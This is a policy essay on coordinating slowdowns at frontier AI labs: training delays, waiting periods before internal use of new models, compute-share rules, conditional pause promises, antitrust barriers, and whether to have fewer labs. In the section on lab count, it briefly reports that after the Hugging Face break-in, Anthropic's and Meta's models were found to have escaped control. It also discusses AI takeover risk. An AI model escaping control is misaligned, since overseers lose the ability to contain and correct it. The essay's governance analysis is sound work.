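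Critics can reasonably ask why Anthropic could not have kept a narrower promise, such as a minimum wait for every new frontier model. The 14-day experiment is a small move in that direction. Amodei also points out that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but says it doesn't always. A rival planning its next training run needs to know whether Anthropic will make such a sacrifice.

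### How much time the delay and the wait would buy

Forecasters have estimated how long each measure would delay later milestones. The AI Futures Project reports results for two of these milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, would match the best humans at AI research and automate it completely. The second, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, could automate nearly all white-collar work. The table also includes a separate estimate by Gould and Bostock.

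| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months |
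| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5–5 months |

The AI Futures Project's figures are medians, and Lifland says the ranges behind the 60-to-90-day results are wide. Those results also assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous.

The six-week pretraining delay could matter less than the two-week wait because it happens once and leaves research running. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods until January, and the run can then use whatever they have found. Amodei said this will make up for far from all of the delay, which could still be true of the next model's completion date. The AI Futures Project's estimate is about the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which would come later, and by then the company could have recovered most of the lost time.

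The waiting period slows the research by keeping the lab's best model out of it, and this happens again with each new model. annawang (2026) proposes a similar rule in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. That rule restricts the use of new models instead of their training, partly because delaying training would create an overhang of unused methods.

Suppose each new model makes research r times as fast as the previous model did, and the lab waits w days before using it. During each wait, the lab does work that the new model would have let it do in w/r days, so it loses w(1 − 1/r) days. The table gives this loss for a 14-day wait.

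| Research speed with each new model | Days lost per model | Days lost over six models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 | 14 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 4.7 | 28 |
| Twice as fast | 7 | 42 |
| No research at all during the wait | 14 | 84 |

The last row is Häggström's estimate. He assumed that there would be six more generations of Claude before Anthropic lost control and that no progress would happen during the waits, and he called these assumptions optimistic. The other rows allow for research with the previous model, so they come out lower. The speed-ups are invented, and the published estimates do not come from this formula. But the formula shows why a 14-day wait can produce a total of two weeks in one estimate and five in another without either being wrong.

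It also suggests why the estimated delay is longer for later milestones. An AI that can do nearly all white-collar work is more model generations away than one that can only do AI research, so more waits come before it. Superintelligence is presumably further away still, so Gould and Bostock's 37 days may differ from the AI Futures Project's two to four weeks mainly because Gould and Bostock measure to a later point. Their assumptions about how much AI speeds up research could also matter, and comparing the headline figures doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

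All these figures could be too high for the industry as a whole if rivals do not wait. Lifland gives the delay from a 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, but does not specify what other labs do. The figure is best read as the delay if all the labs that matter wait, or as the delay to Anthropic's own progress if only Anthropic waits. The same caution applies to Gould and Bostock's 37 days.

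With a nine-week lead, Anthropic could complete the 14-day waits alone and still be ahead, since they would set it back about four weeks by the later of the AI Futures Project's two milestones. A 60-to-90-day wait would use up almost the whole lead by the first milestone and far more than the lead by the second. This is a fair practical reason for Anthropic to start with a short wait, but it doesn't show that 14 days is the longest it could wait and stay ahead. A wait of 20 or 30 days might also fit within such a lead.

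Even if every rival waited too, these measures would provide only about a month of the year or two Amodei hopes for. The waits account for four weeks and the pretraining delay for three days.

### Restraint or schedule?

The main evidence that Anthropic would otherwise have started pretraining in November is the company's own statement. Labs don't pretrain continuously, and Anthropic had released two new models three weeks before the announcement. On LessWrong, a commenter called Archimedes asks whether the company had finished pretraining one generation and planned to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders would have trouble telling a deliberate delay from a normal gap between training runs.

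Anthropic probably did not invent the delay, for three reasons. Moving more than 100 technical employees, including senior leaders, would waste much of their time if the delay were only for show. Jacob Young, replying to Archimedes, expects that someone inside would expose a false claim. The company is also now publicly traded, so misleading investors about its plans could have legal consequences. But a real delay could still have been convenient, for instance because the data centers or the training data were not ready.

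The new evaluators could help settle such questions, but only if they can publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may be a sensible precaution, but rivals and the public have to rely on METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence for them.

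A lab could make its restraint easier to check by filing its training schedule with an evaluator before deciding to delay. The evaluator could later confirm that the lab had the chips, data and staff to start on the original date. An extension by Anthropic in January would also be informative, especially if a rival had just released a stronger model, because Anthropic would then be giving up more.

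It is even harder to tell whether one lab's restraint caused another's. Anthropic's November delay came about three months after OpenAI's pause, but Amodei's September essay cites the Hugging Face break-in and the speed of recent progress as the reasons for caution. Both labs may have been reacting to the same events rather than to each other, and three decisions by two companies are too few to tell which. If a rival quietly postponed a training run in response, the public record would not show it.

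In all three cases, Anthropic or OpenAI delayed training or release rather than making its next model only slightly more capable. After the delay, Anthropic's January run could produce a slightly larger gain in capability than a November run would have, because its researchers will have had six more weeks to improve their methods.

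## Would fewer labs make joint restraint easier, and at what cost?

Joint restraint would be easier with fewer labs, but merging labs for that purpose would probably do more harm than good. The group is already small, since only about five labs can sustain a research program at the frontier. They mainly lack a reliable way to check what the others are doing and a clearly legal way to agree, and merging two or three of them would not provide either.

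### Why a small group can hold together

Two labs have one pairwise relationship to manage, five labs have ten, and ten labs have 45. A small group can agree more quickly on what counts as a new model or as safety research, and each member has fewer rivals to watch. Each member also has more to lose if the agreement collapses.

Economists explain that last effect with a standard model of cartels, groups of competitors that agree to limit output. Suppose N equal labs hold back together and split a fixed monthly profit. A lab that secretly races takes the whole profit until the others notice, after which everyone races and nobody earns anything. Suppose also that each lab values a profit 5 percent less for every month of delay. Cheating is then worth no more than restraint as long as 0.95^T is at least 1 − 1/N, where T is the number of months the others take to notice.

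| Number of labs | Longest detection time at which cheating doesn't pay |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5 months |
| 3 | 7.9 months |
| 5 | 4.4 months |
| 10 | 2.1 months |

If labs share profits equally and one that cheats takes the whole profit, cheating doubles a lab's income in a group of two and multiplies it by ten in a group of ten.

The inputs are invented, and the model overstates how easy punishment would be. Labs would punish a lab that cheated by racing again, which would endanger them too, so the cheating lab might not believe the threat. It might also have a lead that nobody could close by the time the others noticed. Real labs would therefore need to detect cheating sooner than the table indicates.

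### Why a small group can still fail

Each lab may think it is the most careful one. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a lab that believes this will conclude it should keep going. The argument that AI is more likely to go well if Anthropic builds it would sound just as convincing at OpenAI with OpenAI's name in place of Anthropic's. Labs that reason this way might agree that the industry should slow down, but each could still insist on terms that leave it ahead.

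The last lab to join also gains the most by staying out. Once four of five labs have slowed down, the fifth faces little competition and already enjoys most of the added safety. Yet its restraint is the most valuable to everyone else. In the earlier example, where each lab has a 20 percent chance of making a large jump, the first of five labs to rule out such a jump reduces the industry's risk by 8 percentage points, while the last reduces it by 20. A holdout can therefore bargain for weaker terms, and in a small group no other lab can take its place.

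Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, denies that labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Irving's argument that the situation is now so dangerous that a lab should stop whatever the others do, and that one lab's stopping makes it easier for the rest. Irving adds that this depends on how great the danger is. Mowshowitz was not yet convinced, but was less sure than before the Hugging Face break-in. If Irving is right, a lab can justify holding back without an agreement, but would still need one to limit the largest jump anyone else makes.

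### Promises to stop if others do

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Such a conditional promise requires little of a lab until others act. If five labs each promise to stop once the other four have stopped, all five can keep their promises without any of them stopping.

The labs could solve this by having every promise take effect on the same day, once a named group had signed. Many treaties work this way. The group would have to include enough labs for their restraint to matter, but few enough that all of them were likely to sign. If each lab has a 90 percent chance of signing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them sign is 81 percent for two labs, 59 percent for five and 35 percent for ten. A condition that covered only the two or three leaders would be the easiest to meet, but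 it would leave out the labs that are behind, which may be the most tempted to push ahead.

Anthropic's conditions for a pause are demanding. According to Felstead, the company wants several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others have stopped. It also says a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Without those rules, a lab could always find some rival that had not done enough.

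Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* describes a commitment that one lab could make alone. The lab would work out how fast it could advance safely and commit to going no faster, unless that would put it behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". The word "demonstrably" matters because a lab that could invoke the exception on suspicion alone would hardly be bound by the commitment. An outside evaluator with access to both labs could compare their caution more fairly than either lab could.

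Rivals have reason to want more than a statement, given the labs' past promises. In a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that each had once promised to stop or delay in dangerous conditions. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would halt development if a model reached a "critical" level of capability without strong safeguards. When OpenAI applied that label to Astra, it locked the model down and took extra precautions, but Altman still planned to release Astra soon. OpenAI could say that it had kept its promise, because OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were strong enough.

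Labs might build trust in smaller steps. The AI Futures Project suggests that if every lab trusted the same risk assessments, one lab could lower its risk a little, see whether the others matched it, and then go further. But the group calls this very fragile, since one defection could send everyone back to racing.

### What the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks for

On July 28, 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

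The signers asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, which helps explain why so many people signed. The letter had 1,224 signatures a day later, when Mowshowitz reported on it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by August 2. An early tally included 546 signers from Anthropic (about 10 percent of staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3 percent) and 199 from Google and DeepMind (about 2 percent). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, as Axios reports.

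SpaceXAI was the one large American lab missing from the list. Musk responded favorably to Amodei's essay in September, so the company may not be set on staying out, but his response doesn't commit it to anything.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thinks the letter understates the danger. He objects that it opens with AI's benefits when experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or over 90 percent. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is soft but thinks the signatures justify it. Vague wording makes coordination harder, though, because people who signed with different dangers in mind may disagree about when to slow down and by how much. In November, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knew what pacing would mean in practice, and warned that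 policymakers might adopt a flawed version if nobody developed a better one first.

### Proposals for industry-wide limits

In August the AI Futures Project published four options for the US government. In the simplest, the government could temporarily stop labs from improving their models, for example by making them use all their compute to serve customers. A longer-lasting rule would set minimum shares, such as 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research.

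Labs would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. Regulators would then not have to separate safety research from capability research, which often overlap. If a lab used the safety share to improve its models, its rivals would benefit from work that it alone had paid for. But labs may keep their best methods out of research they have to publish, which would make the research less relevant to their strongest models. The group would therefore begin with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it once the publication rules worked.

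Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers whether labs should take compute for safety research from customers or from capability research. In one scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed. Taking compute from customers, mostly early on, lowers it to 51 percent. This is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research, under the same limit on lost customer services. Labs might accept taking compute from customers more readily than a slowdown because it doesn't delay their next models, but it would cost them revenue and still leave an enormous risk.

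Under the AI Futures Project's third option, labs could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's waiting period works the same way but starts at 60 to 90 days. A longer wait would give people more time to discover a model's flaws before a lab used it to build the next one. With a longer wait, the public would also usually have a model before its developer used it for research.

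The last option is to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require it to stay below 1 percent a month. The AI Futures Project assumes three frontier companies. If each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe would be about 42 percent. It would be about 30 percent with two companies and 60 percent with five. The limit for each company therefore has to become stricter as the number of companies grows to keep the total risk the same.

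Amodei's proposed law has five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI-driven research, and pacing. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and wanting companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

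The main disagreement is over what should trigger a slowdown. Lifland prefers caps on research compute, while Amodei would block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving toward a cliff, planning to brake at the edge. Westover also argues that nobody knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so assessors under pressure would approve dangerous models. This is a change of emphasis for the AI Futures Project, which in August called risk limits probably the ideal system but hard to run well.

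Compute caps are easier to check, but they restrict safe work. Dean and Larsen estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

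None of these rules directly limits how much more capable one model can be than the last. Amodei's proposed power to block training comes closest, because a regulator could refuse a run that looked like too large a jump. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities, perhaps with an index like Epoch AI's, and adjust the compute shares if progress was too fast. Regulators could use the same measurements to limit the size of each jump in capability.

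### Why every limit depends on knowing who holds the compute

A lab could get around almost any of these limits by using chips that nobody was monitoring. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that labs should regularly report how they use their compute, and auditors should verify the reports, before anyone sets limits.

| Rule | What an enforcer has to know |
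|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and published safety research | How much compute the lab has in total, and what it does with each part |
| Waiting period or age limit for models used in AI research | Every place where the lab could run its newest model |
| Monthly risk limit | Which training runs and experiments are planned or under way |
| Power to block training | Which companies have enough chips for a dangerous run |

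A small amount of hidden compute could defeat a strict cap. Suppose a lab reports 1 million H100e and may use 5 percent of that, or 50,000, for capability research. If it secretly rents another 100,000 for this research, it triples its research compute but increases its total by only a tenth.

Labs could also have other companies do the research for them. The AI Futures Project warns that an outside firm could use a lab's model to generate training data and sell the data back, making the research look like ordinary customer use. The Project proposes banning labs from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. Auditors would have to check compliance inside each lab, and they could use cloud companies' records of who rents their chips to help find compute that a lab had not declared.

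With fewer labs, auditors would have fewer sets of records to check, but they would still have to look for research on compute outside those labs. Most of the world's AI compute was outside the five largest labs at the end of 2025, and someone could be hiding part of a research program on any large block of it.

### May competing labs lawfully agree to slow down?

Labs that agree to pause together without the government's help probably take a serious legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal almost automatically. Felstead warns that a court could see a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, since the labs would be agreeing not to develop or sell certain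 products.

Safety may not be a good defense against an antitrust claim. In a 1978 case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. A court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought the product. But the labs could spend years in court finding out, and would owe three times the damages if they lost.

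The legal risk depends on how the labs coordinate. A lab that pauses alone has no agreement to defend. Labs face less risk if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor than if they sign one with each other, but their promises could still look like a joint restriction. Features such as inspections, notices and penalties would make a pause reliable, but they are also the clearest evidence of an agreement.

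On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The subscribers want to represent others across the country. Their evidence includes Amodei's essay of September 12, the public support it received that day from Altman, Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and the July letter.

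This looks like weak evidence of an agreement. The executives endorsed a general idea but set no common timetable or limit. Anthropic and OpenAI also both released stronger models that autumn. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Even a weak case may discourage labs from discussing anything more specific.

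Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a waiver that would let labs discuss a slowdown without officials having to take part. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is understandable, because labs that met to compare training plans could easily discuss prices too. Having fewer labs would make it easier for them to agree on prices as well as on a slowdown.

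Felstead also opposes a general exemption and would start with guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Felstead wants the guidelines to explain when the agencies would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of treating the pause as automatically illegal. Guidance would reassure cautious lawyers, but it would not bind state attorneys general or stop customers from suing.

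Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, proposes an industry group with narrow antitrust protection, modeled on a section of the Defense Production Act that allows voluntary agreements for national defense. Members could share safety practices, pay for independent testing and coordinate delays. A law requiring labs to stop at specified levels of capability would carry even less antitrust risk, because labs would be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves to stop.

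### Should there be fewer frontier labs?

Race models provide the clearest argument for having fewer labs. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, with the same values as before, merging five teams into four lowers the probability of disaster from 80 to 75 percent. Merging three into two lowers it from 67 to 50 percent, and merging the last two lowers it to zero. Most of the benefit comes from the final mergers, which also concentrate power the most.

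Competition with China is another argument for having fewer labs. If China had pooled all its compute in one project at the end of 2025, that project would have had only a little more than OpenAI alone. The five largest American labs combined would have had about three times as much as China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the overall American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one and considers the possibility that China could pool its compute while the US could not.

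Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought examined the most extreme form of this idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would end the race among Western labs, but they thought it might intensify the race with China, which could see it as a bid for dominance. They were unsure whether it would improve security, because a government-backed project could protect its models better but rival states would also try harder to steal from it. They expected it to concentrate power much more than several competing projects would, which was a large part of why they leaned against it.

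The people who controlled the only frontier lab would decide who could use the strongest AI and for what, and customers, employees and governments would have no comparable lab to turn to. Supporters can reply that a race may end with one winner anyway, and that a public project would at least answer to voters. This reply has some force if AI research speeds up so much that a small lead becomes permanent, but less if labs can slow down under a common rule, which would keep several of them close together.

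A single lab's mistakes would also affect everyone. If every important service ran on one family of models, one undetected flaw could appear in all of them at once. Having several labs provides some protection. Suppose each of three labs has a 30 percent chance of missing a flaw in a training method they all use. If they search independently, the chance that all three miss it is under 3 percent, though the others benefit only if a lab that finds the flaw tells them. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta reviewed their own tests and reported that their models had escaped control too. If there were only one project, no other lab could do such a review. But each additional lab is another place where a catastrophe could start, so extra labs help only if they learn from one another.

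Rules meant to restrain the leading labs could unintentionally reduce the number of labs. A new lab with no product would struggle to meet a requirement to use 70 percent of its compute for customers. Applying the same percentages to every lab would also preserve the larger labs' advantage. If each lab could have used 5 percent of its compute for capability research at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have had about 87,000 H100e for it and SpaceXAI about 31,000. Lawmakers could exempt small labs, but the exemption would have to end before a lab could make a large jump.

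A common rule for the existing labs seems better than having fewer labs. If the rule worked, it would remove most of the pressure to race and leave competitors in place to find each other's mistakes. The case for merging is strongest if verification fails, because one management can control several research teams more easily than an auditor can check several companies.

### Should the labs set the pace at all?

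David Karpf, who writes about the technology industry, thinks that labs should not decide how fast AI development may go, however few labs there are. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is sincere but argues that his company's interests come first. Karpf points out that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing.

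Karpf's most specific criticism concerns embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by the government's power to impose penalties. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who works at Anthropic for a fifth of its employees' pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

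Amodei's November principles address part of this. They would make evaluators' access a legal requirement, involve government agencies or licensed organizations in testing, and let the government block a model. They leave open who would write the details or pay the evaluators. Karpf would rather see existing regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission hold companies responsible for harm. That would be quicker than creating a new agency, but penalties after the fact are little use against an irreversible catastrophe.

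Governments can misuse this power too. The AI Futures Project warns that officials could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company they dislike, while a compute requirement would apply to every lab and leave less room for judgment. This is a good reason to start with audited compute shares, even if they favor the largest labs, and to give officials wider discretion only after independent assessors have shown that they can do the job.
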